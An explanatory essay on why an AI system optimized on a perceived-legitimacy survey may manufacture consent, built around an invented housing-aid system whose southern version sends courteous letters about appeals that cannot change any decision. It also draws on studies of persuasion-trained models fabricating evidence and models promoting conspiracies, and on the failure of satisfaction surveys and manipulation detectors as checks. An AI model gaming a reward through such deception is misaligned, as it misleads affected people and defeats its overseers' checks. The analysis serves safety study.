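# Why an AI optimizing for perceived legitimacy might manufacture consent

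## The problem and the argument in brief

Anyone who makes decisions about other people, whether a court, a ministry or a company, usually wants those people to accept its authority. Political theorists distinguish *legitimacy*, the right to exercise power over people, from *perceived legitimacy*, people's belief that a power holder has that right. A survey can measure only the belief. Suppose an AI system makes the decisions, and its developers train it to raise perceived legitimacy as measured by a survey. The system can raise the score by making better decisions or by changing what people believe about its decisions. The worry is that training will push it toward the second, so that it manufactures consent when its developers wanted it to earn consent by deciding well.

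### An invented case: housing aid

A hypothetical city has more applicants for housing aid than it can fund. It hands the decisions to an AI system, which ranks applicants, grants or refuses rent subsidies, writes to applicants and can change procedures within a fixed budget. Every quarter, a polling firm asks a sample of residents whether the system has the right to decide who receives aid. The share who say yes is the *legitimacy score*, and engineers retrain the system each quarter to raise it.

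At the start the score is 52 percent. The city runs two versions of the system, one in its northern districts and one in its southern ones. The northern version sets up an appeals process. A refused applicant can send in new documents, and a case officer reads the file afresh and can overturn the refusal. Of 400 appeals, 90 succeed, and some of those expose a mistake in how the system counted irregular income, which the engineers then fix.

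The southern version sends every refused applicant a warm letter that addresses them by name, acknowledges how hard the wait must have been and explains that they may appeal if they disagree. Here too 400 people appeal, but their forms go into a queue where nobody has the power to change a decision, and each appeal ends some weeks later with a second courteous letter. Most residents in the polling sample have never applied for aid and know little more than that an appeal exists. At the next survey, both halves of the city stand at 58 percent.

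The engineers see a gain of six points in both the north and the south. In the north, the score rose because decisions, procedures or accountability improved (*real change*). The south's score rose without real change, which is *perception management*. The *affected people*, those who are subject to the system's decisions, are better off only in the north.

### How a system learns from approval

Optimization is a search for whatever makes some number as high as possible. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, the system tries actions and receives a number, the *reward*, that grades them. An algorithm then adjusts the system so that highly rewarded actions become more likely. The method is attractive where good behaviour is hard to specify, because nobody has to write down the right actions in advance. But anything the reward leaves out has no direct effect on what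 the system learns.

Developers can't measure legitimacy or helpfulness directly, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing they care about. Language models learn from a proxy for human approval. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the procedure in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's judgements about which answers are better, and use them to train a second model, a "reward model", that can score any new answer. Finally, the first model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the first model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that scored highly.

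Most developers add a brake to that last step. In slightly simplified notation the reward becomes

r = r_θ − λ · D_KL(π_RL ‖ π_ref),

where r_θ is the reward model's score, D_KL measures how far the answers of the model in training (π_RL) have drifted from those of the model at the start of this stage (π_ref), and λ sets how heavily the drift counts. A large λ keeps the model close to its old habits. But the penalty falls on change of any sort and has no term for honesty. A kind letter to a disappointed applicant is close to what a language model would write anyway, so the brake would probably do little to hold back the southern version.

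Training runs of this kind often show a pattern that Lambert calls over-optimization. The reward keeps climbing, while the quality the developers wanted improves for a time, peaks and then declines. In overfitting, a more familiar problem, a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimized model has instead become better at earning the reward, but the reward is a proxy that never quite matched what the developers wanted. Lambert thinks a reward learned from human preferences will always have this flaw to some degree.

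In the housing case, the proxy is two steps removed from legitimacy, which is what the city ought to care about. Residents' beliefs stand in for legitimacy, and survey answers stand in for those beliefs. Perception management can work at either step. The southern letters changed beliefs without changing the decisions. A system with some control over the survey could improve the answers without changing even the beliefs, by rewording the question or steering the pollsters toward residents who have never received a refusal.

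### "The manufacture of consent"

*Manufactured consent* is, roughly, expressed acceptance that is either fabricated or produced by influence that bypasses or corrupts people's judgement. The phrase is about a century old, and the writers who made it famous disagreed about whether manufacturing consent was a danger or a professional skill.

In *Liberty and the News*, the American journalist Walter Lippmann (1920) wrote that people were wondering whether government by consent could survive when "the manufacture of consent is an unregulated private enterprise". Histories usually trace the phrase "the manufacture of consent" to his writing two years later. He was criticizing newspapers whose owners and editors, fresh from wartime propaganda, decided what the public ought to know and therefore what it would believe.

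Lippmann's *Public Opinion* (1922) is cooler in tone, and its position is less clear. Lippmann wrote that the creation of consent is a very old art that democracy was supposed to have ended. It had instead improved, because psychological research and modern communications had based it on analysis rather than rules of thumb. He warned that citizens who trust their own spontaneous judgement expose themselves to "forms of persuasion that we cannot verify". Yet the same chapter allows that in an emergency, manipulating masses through symbols may be the only quick way to get something critical done. Another remark in the chapter closely fits the southern letters: once people have had their day in court, and provided that things turn out well, most of them "do not stop to consider how much our opinion affected the business in hand". Things did not turn out well for the southern applicants, but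 nothing went wrong for the residents who make up most of the polling sample.

Edward Bernays, a publicist who helped found the public relations business, described the engineering of consent as the use of scientific principles and tried practices to get people to support ideas and programmes. In *The Engineering of Consent* (1947), he called it "the very essence of the democratic process". His engineer takes stock of money and staff, studies what the public believes and why, picks themes that appeal to its motives, and then stages events that newspapers will report. Bernays argued that leaders often cannot wait for the public to understand an issue, though they should use education as far as they can. He admitted that demagogues could use the same techniques with equal success, and that people whose conduct does not warrant good will can still win it and hold it long enough "to do a lot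 of damage", though they cannot keep it in the long run. If engineers retrain an AI system every quarter, its score may never reflect whether it keeps the public's good will over the long run.

Bernays liked to say that Lippmann had supplied the theory and he had supplied the practice. Jansen (2013), in *Semantic Tyranny*, compares Lippmann's 1922 book with the one Bernays published a year later and concludes that Bernays turned a critique of propaganda into an advertisement for it, at one point using a quotation that Lippmann never wrote. Later critics of public relations, including Noam Chomsky, took Bernays's version of Lippmann at face value. Jansen's case against Bernays is convincing because the paper sets the passages side by side. Jansen's further claim that no literate reader could miss Lippmann's critical intent goes too far, because Lippmann feared propaganda but conceded, when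 discussing emergencies, that large societies could not always do without it.

The phrase is now best known from *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), a book on the American news media by the economist Edward Herman and the linguist Noam Chomsky. They condemned the practice and explained it differently from Bernays. His engineer has a client and a plan, whereas they described a set of pressures: concentrated ownership, dependence on advertisers, reliance on official sources, organized complaints against unwelcome coverage, and anticommunism. These pressures filter the news until what remains mostly suits the powerful, even if every editor sincerely believes what the paper prints. An AI system under optimization is closer to their account than to Bernays's, because optimization selects for consent even if nobody planned the means.

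### Five premises

The argument that such a system will tend to manufacture consent has five premises.

1. Perceived legitimacy can rise without any rise in legitimacy.
2. A system that developers optimize on the legitimacy score receives the same reward whether the score rose through real change or through perception management.
3. Perception management is often the cheaper of the two.
4. The system is able to do it.
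5. The usual checks do not reliably tell the two apart.

If all five hold, optimizing the score favours perception management over real change. Some perception management is harmless. A truthful letter that explains a fair procedure may raise the score without changing the procedure, and it leaves the reader's judgement intact. But nothing in the score limits the system to truthful letters, and sending letters that promise a non-functioning appeal is already manufacturing consent.

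Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested a reward of this kind in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They had small language models play the prosecutor in cases from the historical records of London's central criminal court. Another language model played the juror and reported after each of three rounds how likely it was to convict. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward was the change in that likelihood. The prosecutor was supposed to argue from a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count the claims that had no basis in it. Against a stubborn juror, which began at a 10 percent chance of conviction, training raised one model's average gain from 49 to 86 percentage points. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

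Honest argument also worked in this game. When Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 of these exchanges, they found that appeals to logic were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, as were misrepresentation, coercive language and fabrication. The reward did not distinguish between them, so training could amplify whichever successful habits were easiest to find. This result bears directly on the second premise, which concerns what the reward leaves out. It does not show how residents would respond to a letter, because the juror was a machine and conviction in a criminal trial is a different matter from the right to allocate housing.

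The two halves of the housing example differ in cost. The northern appeal needs case officers, and each of its 90 successful applicants draws a subsidy from an already inadequate budget. It may even hurt the score for a while, because every reversal publicly shows that the system made a mistake. The southern letters cost next to nothing. With equal gains and a fixed budget, the southern version leaves money for more letters, or for anything else that moves the survey. The premise includes the word "often" because some real improvements are cheap, such as a corrected form, and a deception can become very expensive once a newspaper discovers that the appeals go no further than a queue.

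Language models can already move people's beliefs in either direction. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told several leading models that they could lie and had them talk with people about conspiracy theories. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in a theory, with no consistent advantage for the truth. But a simple instruction to use only accurate information made the models much worse at promoting the theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Whether a system can manage perceptions therefore depends on its instructions and training as well as its skill.

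The same experiment gives a reason to doubt one obvious check, asking people how the system treated them. Participants whom the AI had argued *into* a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative and more collaborative than those it had argued out of one, and they reported more trust in AI. A satisfaction survey would therefore have favoured the conversations that promoted conspiracy theories. Another check is to scan a system's messages for manipulative tactics. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of 1,035 conversations between people and AI systems, reports that existing methods can identify such tactics, but that the results do not correspond to how far people's beliefs moved. An auditor using these methods might miss a letter that persuaded half the city while flagging a clumsy one that persuaded nobody.

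The conclusion describes a tendency that holds only under these conditions. If the southern version could only rank applicants, with no control over letters or procedures, it would lose most of its means of managing perceptions. If an inspector could follow a sample of appeals to the end, the letters would no longer benefit the system. The tendency is also stronger the harder the engineers push on the score. A city that looks at the survey once a year puts far less pressure on its system than one that retrains on it every quarter.

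The letters scored well, so retraining made similar letters more likely. That is the whole mechanism, and it doesn't require a system that wants power or knows it is deceiving anyone. To test for such awareness, Wei and colleagues showed their prosecutor models invented claims and asked whether each was a true fact of the case. Some inventions were deceptions in the ordinary sense, because the model could identify the claim as false but had made it anyway. In other cases the model accepted its own invention as part of the evidence. As training continued, the models became worse at spotting the inventions, even though the inventions became easier to spot. If an official asked the southern version whether its appeals work, it might confidently answer yes without concealing any knowledge to the contrary.

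## Having the right to decide and being believed to have it

Suppose an applicant who was refused aid in the hypothetical city asks what gives the housing system the right to decide who receives it. Replying that 58 percent of residents think the system has that right would be a poor answer, because the applicant wants to know whether those residents are correct. The argument's first premise, that perceived legitimacy can rise without any rise in legitimacy, depends on what a better answer would be. Political philosophers have disagreed about that for centuries.

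### Where a right to decide could come from

Philosophers trace the right to rule to different sources, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes the main ones. John Locke, writing in the seventeenth century, traced it to consent. He argued that people are naturally free of one another's rule, so a government has authority over them only if they have openly or tacitly agreed to transfer authority to it. In his view, the government loses that authority if it breaks the natural law, the moral rules that bound everyone before governments existed.

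The American philosopher John Rawls asked what could justify coercing citizens who disagree deeply about religion and morality. According to *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024), he answered that power is legitimate only if its holders exercise it under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. This standard is less demanding than justice, so on his view a legitimate institution can still be unjust.

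The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described authority as a service. In his view, a person or institution has legitimate authority over someone if that individual is likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by working those reasons out alone. For example, a captain entering an unfamiliar harbour already has reason to avoid the rocks, and will avoid them more reliably by obeying the pilot.

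On other theories, the right to decide comes from a fair procedure. Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about democratic authorization, in which everyone has equal influence over the rules they must all live under. They think different kinds of power may need different sources of legitimacy, and that consent might be enough for a trivial service but not for decisions about bail or welfare.

An inspector of the housing system would check different things depending on which of these theories they held. A follower of Locke would check whether applicants had agreed to the system's authority and had any real alternative. A follower of Raz would check whether the system had reached the neediest applicants more reliably than the case officers who came before it. A democrat would check whether the elected council had voted to hand over the power and had a way to take it back. Residents' opinions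 could be useful evidence for all three inspectors, but none would treat being believed to have the right to decide as the same as having it.

### Belief as a social fact

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) argued that self-interest, habit and personal loyalty are not a reliable enough basis for a system of authority. Obedience normally also depends on "the belief in legitimacy". People may hold this belief because an order is very old, because they have faith in a leader, or because they trust that the rules are legal. Weber generalized from experience that every system of authority tries to establish and cultivate this belief, so an AI system that did the same would be continuing a very old practice.

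Most social scientists follow Weber in using "legitimacy" to mean the belief that a government has the right to decide. This belief helps explain why some governments have to rely on force more than others, and researchers can record it without first settling whether the government actually has that right.

The right and the belief are separate facts, so they can combine in four ways.

| | Most people under the power believe in the right | Many people under the power deny it |
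|---|---|---|
| **The holder has the right** | South Africa's government after the 1994 election, the first open to adults of every race, whose result the main losing parties accepted | The US Supreme Court of the 1950s, when it ruled against segregated schools and about a hundred Southern members of Congress called the ruling an abuse of judicial power |
| **The holder lacks the right** | Wells Fargo before its scandal of 2016, a respected bank whose employees were opening accounts in customers' names without asking them | South Africa's government under apartheid, which denied the vote to the Black majority and faced mass resistance from it |

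Most theories of legitimacy would support these placements, though a philosopher could dispute some of them. The Wells Fargo case comes from Stone and Mittelstadt, who list the bank with Volkswagen and Enron as companies that the public thought upstanding until their misconduct came to light. Publicity can move a power holder from one column to the other, as it did with Wells Fargo, but the bank had no more right to open those accounts before the news broke than after. Moving up a row is harder, and in South Africa it took a new constitution and giving millions of people the vote.

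### Beetham's objection to Weber

David Beetham, a British political theorist, wrote in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) that Weber's influence on this subject has been "an almost unqualified disaster". Writing as a social scientist, he objected to Weber's definition because he thought it led to bad explanations, not because he wanted his colleagues to grade governments against a universal moral standard. If legitimacy is belief, and belief is whatever the powerful instil, then the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because their public relations were poor. A researcher who thinks this way has no reason to look for anything wrong with the system of rule.

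Beetham argues that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of the people under it. His test is whether the power holder fits what people value, rather than, as for Weber, what people think of the power holder. Beetham's example is the British electoral system. The British believed that elections should produce a representative parliament, but the voting rules were producing results further and further from the votes cast. Beetham thought the system had begun to lose legitimacy before the public acknowledged it, and without any change in the public's values. A pollster asking about the right to govern in those years would have missed the loss.

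Beetham also identified parts of legitimacy that are not beliefs. His full account has three levels: the power holder must follow established rules, those rules must be justifiable by beliefs that rulers and ruled share, and the ruled must have done something that counts in their society as consenting, such as voting or swearing an oath. Evidence for all three is public, and Beetham thinks researchers should examine it rather than ask people whether they think a power is legitimate.

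The southern version of the housing system fails Beetham's test of legitimacy because its appeals conflict with the residents' own standards. Residents believe that an appeal is a chance to have a decision changed, and the southern appeal offers no such chance. The letters only hide this conflict. Perceived legitimacy rose by six points, but legitimacy in Beetham's sense did not change.

Beetham's account holds up less well against a more thorough system. Suppose the southern version spent several years persuading residents that appeals waste public money and that a modern city does not need them. Once they agreed, the lack of a working appeal would no longer offend their standards, and the power would be easier to justify in terms of their beliefs. His second level protects against lies about how the power holder behaves, but it offers little protection when the power holder has changed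 the values by which people judge it.

### The same confusion about automated decisions

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that people who write about automated decision systems have inherited Weber's definition and often fail to notice what it leaves out. They quote scholars who define the legitimacy of data as a shared belief that the data are sound, or the legitimacy of a company as a judgement about how well its actions fit prevailing values. But someone who calls it illegitimate for the police to identify suspects by facial recognition means that the police have no right to do it, and could still say so if every poll found that people thought it legitimate.

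The charge of confusion fits some of the quotations better than others. Waldman and Martin, who are on the list, asked when people perceive algorithmic decisions as legitimate, which is an empirical question. Stone and Mittelstadt concede that some of these writers may only be studying beliefs, which can be worth doing. Public disapproval can force a company to change, as campaigns against sweatshop labour at Nike's and Apple's suppliers showed. The mistake is to treat the answer to the empirical question as if it settled whether anyone should have the power.

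More usefully, Stone and Mittelstadt list reasons why people are especially likely to be wrong about whether a decision-maker has the right to decide when it is a machine. People become reluctant to re-examine an institution once it is part of their daily lives. They tend to see a computer's output as objective, and large quantities of data make a system look more legitimate. Companies also keep many of these systems secret, so the public can't inspect them. Stone and Mittelstadt take these effects from earlier research and do not measure them, so their size is uncertain. But each could raise perceived legitimacy in the housing case without giving the system any more right to decide, even if nobody at the city chose to deceive anyone.

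Another objection in the same paper also applies to the northern version. Many writers treat a system as legitimate if it is accurate, efficient and fair. Stone and Mittelstadt reply with the case of an excellent investor whose friend is hopeless with money. The investor would make better choices than the friend, and would make them considerately, but has no right to take over the friend's bank account. Someone who would use a power well may still have no right to it. On this view, the northern appeals process, which corrected 90 wrong decisions, improved the use of a power that the system may never have had the right to hold. A follower of Raz would disagree, because on the service view better decisions are part of what creates the right. Either way, real change is better for affected people than courteous letters, but perceived legitimacy may rise after real change without legitimacy itself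 rising.

### A proposal to regulate for belief

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) proposes that lawmakers make perceived legitimacy an explicit aim of AI regulation, alongside safety. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, to mean a widespread belief among the people under a power that its holders exercise it rightfully. Good performance does not guarantee that belief. Social media let huge numbers of people publish, but the public still came to question why a handful of companies should set the rules for speech. Abiri writes that a perfectly benevolent AI could face the same kind of crisis. That AI would belong with the Supreme Court in the table if someone with the authority to put it in charge had done so.

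The proposal has three principles. *Integration* means making the rules for AI in institutions that a society already accepts as its lawmakers. *Familiarity* means publishing rules and reasons in forms that ordinary people know how to read. *Contestation* means letting people have decisions reconsidered by an impartial reviewer who can change the outcome. A regulator who followed all three would mostly bring about real change, and Stone and Mittelstadt would welcome much of it.

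People may believe an authority has the right to decide when it only appears to meet the conditions for having it. Abiri reports survey research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, in which legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made respondents see government policies as more legitimate, even the censorship of online speech. The finding supports the first premise on any theory that requires rights or a democratic say. Abiri warns against "legitimacy-washing", meaning rules that constrain nobody or consultations in which nobody has a voice. But Abiri explains the problem by saying that legal forms lower perceived legitimacy once "audiences read the signals as theater". Residents in the south have not read them that way, and their score rose. A regulator whose only standard was belief would have no grounds to object to theatre that convinced people. Abiri rightly insists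 that the second look must be more than theatrical, but that requirement comes from a standard other than belief.

### If acceptance helps to create the right

The most serious challenge to the first premise comes from philosophers who give belief in legitimacy moral weight of its own. They start from a weakness in theories like Rawls's. It is odd to tell people who detest a government that its power over them is rightful because more reasonable versions of themselves would have agreed to it. If their own judgement deserves respect, what they actually accept must count for something. And if acceptance is part of what makes power legitimate, a system that raises acceptance of its power also makes that power more legitimate.

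Amanda Greene defends a position of this kind in *Legitimacy without Liberalism* (2017). Greene treats Weber's definition as a moral standard, which a state meets if the people it governs think its claim to govern them is valid. The belief matters morally because it shows that the state is stable for a good reason. People who think their government has a right to govern can cooperate peacefully, and the government needs less violence and intimidation. Another advantage is that researchers can measure the belief without first agreeing on a theory of justice. Song reaches a similar result with a different argument in *Legitimacy as Affirmation*. Citizens who affirm a state in effect license it to use its coercive power against them, even if they never did anything Locke would recognize as consent.

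Moral uncertainty strengthens the objection somewhat in the case of AI. There may be no demonstrably correct way to weigh a family with small children against a disabled man living alone, and if so, the city cannot defend its rankings by proving them right. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) describe this as a justificatory gap. Advocates of democratic approaches to AI hope to fill it by giving everyone affected by an AI's rules a say in them, which would make the rules legitimate even though nobody can show that they are correct. One could similarly argue that when proof is impossible, residents' acceptance is the best justification available, and that a six-point increase in acceptance is a real gain.

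But having a say is different from approving afterwards. Steingrüber and Baum require that people have influence over the rules, and they warn that a procedure may be democratic in name only. The southern letters gave nobody any influence. Greene's and Song's arguments are harder to answer because they do not depend on influence. But the first premise is only that perceived legitimacy *can* rise without legitimacy, so one clear case is enough to make it true. To refute it, a critic would have to maintain that acceptance adds to legitimacy however the power holder obtained it.

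Some philosophers come close to saying that. In *Can power be self‐legitimating?* (2019), Cozzaglio and Greene argue that on Weber's account power can produce its own acceptance and still be legitimate, provided people obey because they see the power as matching their values, not out of fear or a calculation of advantage. The southern residents who read the letters and were satisfied seem to meet that condition.

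### Williams's critical theory principle

The British philosopher Bernard Williams was almost as wary as Weber of judging governments by moral theories that stand outside politics. His posthumously published essay in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams, 2005) began from the need for order and safety. A state that secures order by terrorizing people has replaced one danger with another. So a state that claims authority over people, and does not merely overpower them, owes each of them a justification beyond its ability to force them. Williams called this the basic legitimation demand. His example of people outside any such relationship was the Helots, whom ancient Sparta held in subjection. He compared their situation to a war inside the state's borders.

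A justification has to make sense to the people who receive it, but coercive power can manufacture their acceptance by drilling it into them. Williams therefore added what he called the critical theory principle, which says that people's agreement does not count if they accept a justification only because of what the power holder has done to them. Their agreement then comes from the very power "which is supposedly being justified".

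The principle excludes the acceptance from the evidence, though the belief may still be true. In *Critical Responsiveness*, Enzo Rossi compares this to peer review. A journal editor who let scholars review their own submissions would be reckless, even though some of them might judge their work correctly. Power that shapes people's opinion of it is in the same position as those scholars. Rossi thinks this fault in the evidence is enough to discount the opinion, without any appeal to freedom or equality.

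The comparison fits the housing system better than Williams's own wording does, because a letter about appeals threatens nobody and so is not coercive in the ordinary sense. Through the letter, the system reports on its own conduct to people who have no other source, and the report is misleading. The six points in the south are therefore a self-review. They are not evidence that the system has a right to decide, and even if acceptance can help create such a right, acceptance of this kind cannot.

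### The test of civic education

Williams thought the principle sound but saw that it was hard to apply, because someone has to decide what counts as "produced by" the power. For example, democratic states require children to attend school, and many of those schools teach that courts deserve respect and that the losers of an election should accept the result. Adults who believe in their constitution often do so partly because of those lessons. Read literally, the principle would discount their belief, and hardly any state could satisfy it.

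Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, gives indoctrination through compulsory schooling as a standard example of what the principle rules out, because the state ultimately backs attendance with the threat of force. But Aytac also argues that the principle rules out too much. Some people support a state because its power over *other* people matters to their sense of who they are. Their acceptance is a product of the state's power, though nobody has coerced or indoctrinated them. Williams wanted to separate political rule from domination, and these supporters are not dominated. Aytac concludes that the principle should exclude only acceptance that comes from domination, including its subtle forms.

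Another way to narrow it is to ask whether people would still accept the arrangement if they learned how they came to accept it. Geoffrey Hawthorn, who edited Williams's essays, hints at this when he writes that we must hope the disadvantaged can come to see how they came to accept their position. A civics class can pass this test, because pupils who learn that the state designed the course to build support for its institutions, and who have also heard from critics of those institutions, may well go on supporting them. A loyalty drill that punishes doubt would probably fail, as would the southern letters. Few people would still think well of an appeals process after learning that nobody in it can change a decision.

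The narrower test can also distinguish between cases that involve AI. Abiri recommends that schools, public bodies and companies provide regular, "non-promotional" primers on how AI tools work, what values they embed and who governs them. A primer by an independent body that reports the success rate of appeals gives readers a way to check the system's authority. If the housing system wrote the primer itself and its reward depended on the next survey, there would be little reason to expect the primer to stay non-promotional.

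No version of the test handles the most successful indoctrination. People whose values a state has shaped from infancy may learn exactly how the state did it and approve, because they judge the process by the values it gave them. Beetham's account had the same gap. Philosophers have not agreed on how to close it, and an AI system that talked with the same residents for many years might exploit it. The first premise doesn't depend on such situations, though, because the southern letters are a much simpler case.

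### Which theories leave the first premise standing

The premise holds on Raz's theory, where authority depends on whether people *would* act better on their own reasons by following the system's directives. A letter that improves the system's reputation doesn't change that. The premise holds equally on Rawls's theory, which concerns what reasonable people could accept, and on democratic theories, because telling a pollster you approve doesn't give you a share in making the rules. Locke's theory supports it too, because believing that someone has authority is different from agreeing to give it to them. An AI system might be able to talk people into agreeing, but then the dispute would be about when consent is valid.

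On Beetham's account, the premise holds where people are mistaken about what the system does, but it is weaker where the system has changed what they value. The premise also holds on Williams's account, which gives actual acceptance an important role but does not count all of it. Theories like Greene's and Song's weaken the premise. If any sincere belief in the system's right contributes to that right, then the southern letters made the system somewhat more legitimate, and the complaint against them would have to be that they were dishonest or that applicants went without aid. Many readers will see that result as a reason to doubt the theory. Someone who accepts the theory can still object to a system that raises its score by rewording the survey question, because that changes the answers without increasing anyone's belief in the system's right.

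## What surveys of legitimacy measure

The 58 percent of residents who say yes to the pollsters in the housing example may have different reasons. Some believe the system has the right to decide. Others may be pleased with a subsidy, used to the system, or unwilling to criticize it while they have an application pending. All of these answers count equally toward the score. Researchers who study governments, courts and police forces have faced the same problem for more than half a century, and a developer who wanted a better legitimacy score would probably start from their methods.

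### Loyalty to an institution and satisfaction with its decisions

The political scientist David Easton divided political support into two kinds. *Specific support* is satisfaction with the people in office and what they do. *Diffuse support* is attachment to the institution itself, the goodwill that carries it through unpopular decisions. Easton (1975) revisited the distinction in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support*, using Watergate as an example. Distrust of one president was a loss of specific support, but he wondered whether Americans were starting to distrust all presidents, which could be traumatic for a political system.

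Perceived legitimacy is a form of diffuse support. Someone who loses a lawsuit but still thinks the court had the right to decide the case shows diffuse support without specific support. The two are hard to separate in a survey. Easton cited British research in which answers about trust in government depended heavily on what people thought of the politicians then in office.

Pollsters usually ask how much confidence people have in the US Supreme Court or its leaders. In 2018, nearly 80 percent of Americans told Gallup they had at least some. Using a national survey from 2001, Gibson, Caldeira and Spence found in *Measuring attitudes toward the United States Supreme Court* (2003) that such answers mix short-term and long-term judgements of the Court. A few popular rulings could therefore raise confidence without making anyone more willing to accept an unpopular one. Gibson returned to the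 subject in a later article, *Performance Evaluations Are Not Legitimacy Judgments*.

Gibson and colleagues designed an alternative set of questions about whether people would weaken the Court. Respondents agree or disagree with statements such as "The US Supreme Court gets too mixed up in politics", and those who disagree count as loyal. Another statement proposes doing away with the Court if it started making decisions that most people disagree with. Including unpopular decisions in the question helps separate loyalty from satisfaction, but not completely. A respondent who expects the Court to keep ruling their way has a selfish reason to protect it, and one who despises Congress may want something to restrain it.

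The choice of statements also greatly affects the result. In one survey of about 1,500 people, 60 percent rejected doing away with the Court, but only 20 percent rejected the statement about politics. A pollster who dropped the statement about politics would report a more loyal public even though nobody had changed their mind.

Diffuse support is supposed to be durable, but in two experiments reported in *Influence of Politicians on Public Support for the Judiciary*, Armaly changed it with a few sentences. Participants rated seven of these statements. Some then rated the same statements again, and their scores stayed about the same. Others were first told that Hillary Clinton, or Donald Trump in the second experiment, had made the hostile remarks about the Court, and then said whether they agreed. People who liked the politician became less supportive of the Court, and people who disliked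 the politician became more supportive. The change in support differed between people with the coldest and warmest feelings toward the politician by about 32 percent of the possible range for Trump and 46 percent for Clinton. Armaly checked whether participants had learned something about the Court's ideology and found no sign that they had.

The second round attached a politician's name to every statement, so some of these participants may have been agreeing with Clinton or Trump rather than reconsidering the Court. But that would also be a problem for anyone who trained a system on the score, because the score changed even though the Court had done nothing.

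### Feeling obliged to obey

Criminologists took their standard measure of legitimacy from the psychologist Tom Tyler, who argued that people obey the law more because they think the authorities are legitimate than because they fear punishment. His original scale combined support for the police and courts with a sense of duty to obey. In *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support*, Sunshine and Tyler (2003) describe legitimacy as the property that makes people feel an authority is entitled to obedience.

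Justice Tankebe, a criminologist at Cambridge, argues that people can feel a duty to obey an authority without believing it is in the right. According to the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2015), he suggested that the feeling may come from fear or from "dull compulsion", a sense that obedience is just how things are. *A Multidimensional Model of Police Legitimacy* (Tankebe, Reisig and Wang) uses a typical three-item scale. One item describes accepting police decisions as the right thing to do, and another reads "People like me have no choice but to obey the directives of the police". Agreement with the first suggests respect, but agreement with the second could just as easily express resignation or resentment.

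Bottoms and Tankebe (2012), in *Beyond Procedural Justice*, borrow Raz's example of hostage-takers, who have power over people but claim no right to it. Most hostages would agree with a survey item saying they had no choice but to obey, and a researcher who relied on that item would conclude that the hostages saw the gunmen as highly legitimate.

Tankebe and colleagues gave the scale to 516 students in the United States and 444 in Ghana. Its three items scored 0.58 in the United States and 0.54 in Ghana on a common measure of consistency, where researchers usually want at least 0.7. Low scores are what one would expect if the scale mixed different reasons for obeying. The correlation between felt duty and self-reported obedience to the law was 0.36 in the American sample but only 0.11 in the Ghanaian one, though the comparison is rough because the two questionnaires asked about somewhat different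 offences. One explanation the researchers offer is that fear, habit and self-interest may matter more in Ghana, where many people distrust the police.

Bottoms and Tankebe would measure legitimacy by asking about lawfulness, fair procedures, fair outcomes and effectiveness, and treat the felt duty to obey as one of its effects. Tankebe (2013) tested this approach in London in *Viewing Things Differently*. A sample item from the later survey of students is "The police make decisions based on the facts". Fear alone would not make people agree with that statement, unless they feared the interviewer. But few respondents have seen enough police decisions to know whether it is true, so their answers may reflect the police's reputation or what the police say about themselves. The criminologists Worden and McLean compared officers' recorded conduct with citizens' ratings of it, and found that even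 ratings from people with direct experience can be a poor guide to how officers behaved.

The choice of scale would affect what the housing system learned. A system trained on felt duty could earn reward with a cold letter announcing that all decisions are final and that resistance is pointless. If the engineers replaced that scale with the four judgements, a warm letter about thorough and impartial case officers would have the advantage instead, but it would still be perception management.

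### Adding behaviour to attitudes

Gilley (2006), in *The meaning and measure of state legitimacy*, looked at what people do as well as what they tell an interviewer, and scored 72 countries with 83 percent of the world's population. Gilley started from Beetham's three levels (rules, shared beliefs and acts of consent) but assessed the first two mainly by asking citizens for their views, which Beetham had advised against.

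Six of Gilley's nine indicators measure attitudes. One records whether people have "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in the police, and others cover views on human rights or satisfaction with democracy. The remaining three measure behaviour: the share of protests that involve violence, turnout in parliamentary elections, and the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on income, profits and property, which are easier to evade than sales taxes. Gilley put all nine on a scale from 0 to 10 and gave the indicators of moral justification half of the total weight.

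Adding behaviour to the index changed some countries' positions. On attitudes alone, Egypt scored highest of the 72 countries, at 8.64, followed by China at 8.50. Denmark scored 8.20. On the full index, Denmark came first with 7.62 and Egypt fell to 5.01. China fell to 6.58, still ahead of Australia and Britain. Gilley warned that fear, repression and poor information may distort the scores of authoritarian governments, and recommended studying each country in depth before drawing conclusions about it.

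Gilley also distinguished between two reasons for supporting a government. Someone who supports it because it is good at creating jobs, rather than because "I have a job," is judging it from a public point of view, which can count toward legitimacy. The index does not fully separate the two reasons. Its scores correlated at 0.43 with people's satisfaction with their own finances, which Gilley called troubling.

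Behaviour also has causes other than legitimacy. Gilley treats voting as consent because voters are working within the existing political structures. But Australia, Belgium and Uruguay make voting compulsory, and all three score about a point or more higher on the full index than on attitudes, probably partly because of turnout. Across the 72 countries, turnout had almost no correlation with the attitude indicators. Gilley does not regard this as a fault, since the parts of a concept need not correlate, but the result leaves open whether turnout measures a separate part of legitimacy or something else.

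As evidence that the index works, Gilley reports that it correlates at 0.64 with political stability. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Gilley chose the weights partly by checking which indicators correlated with stability, and because a government can also keep a country stable by imprisoning its opponents.

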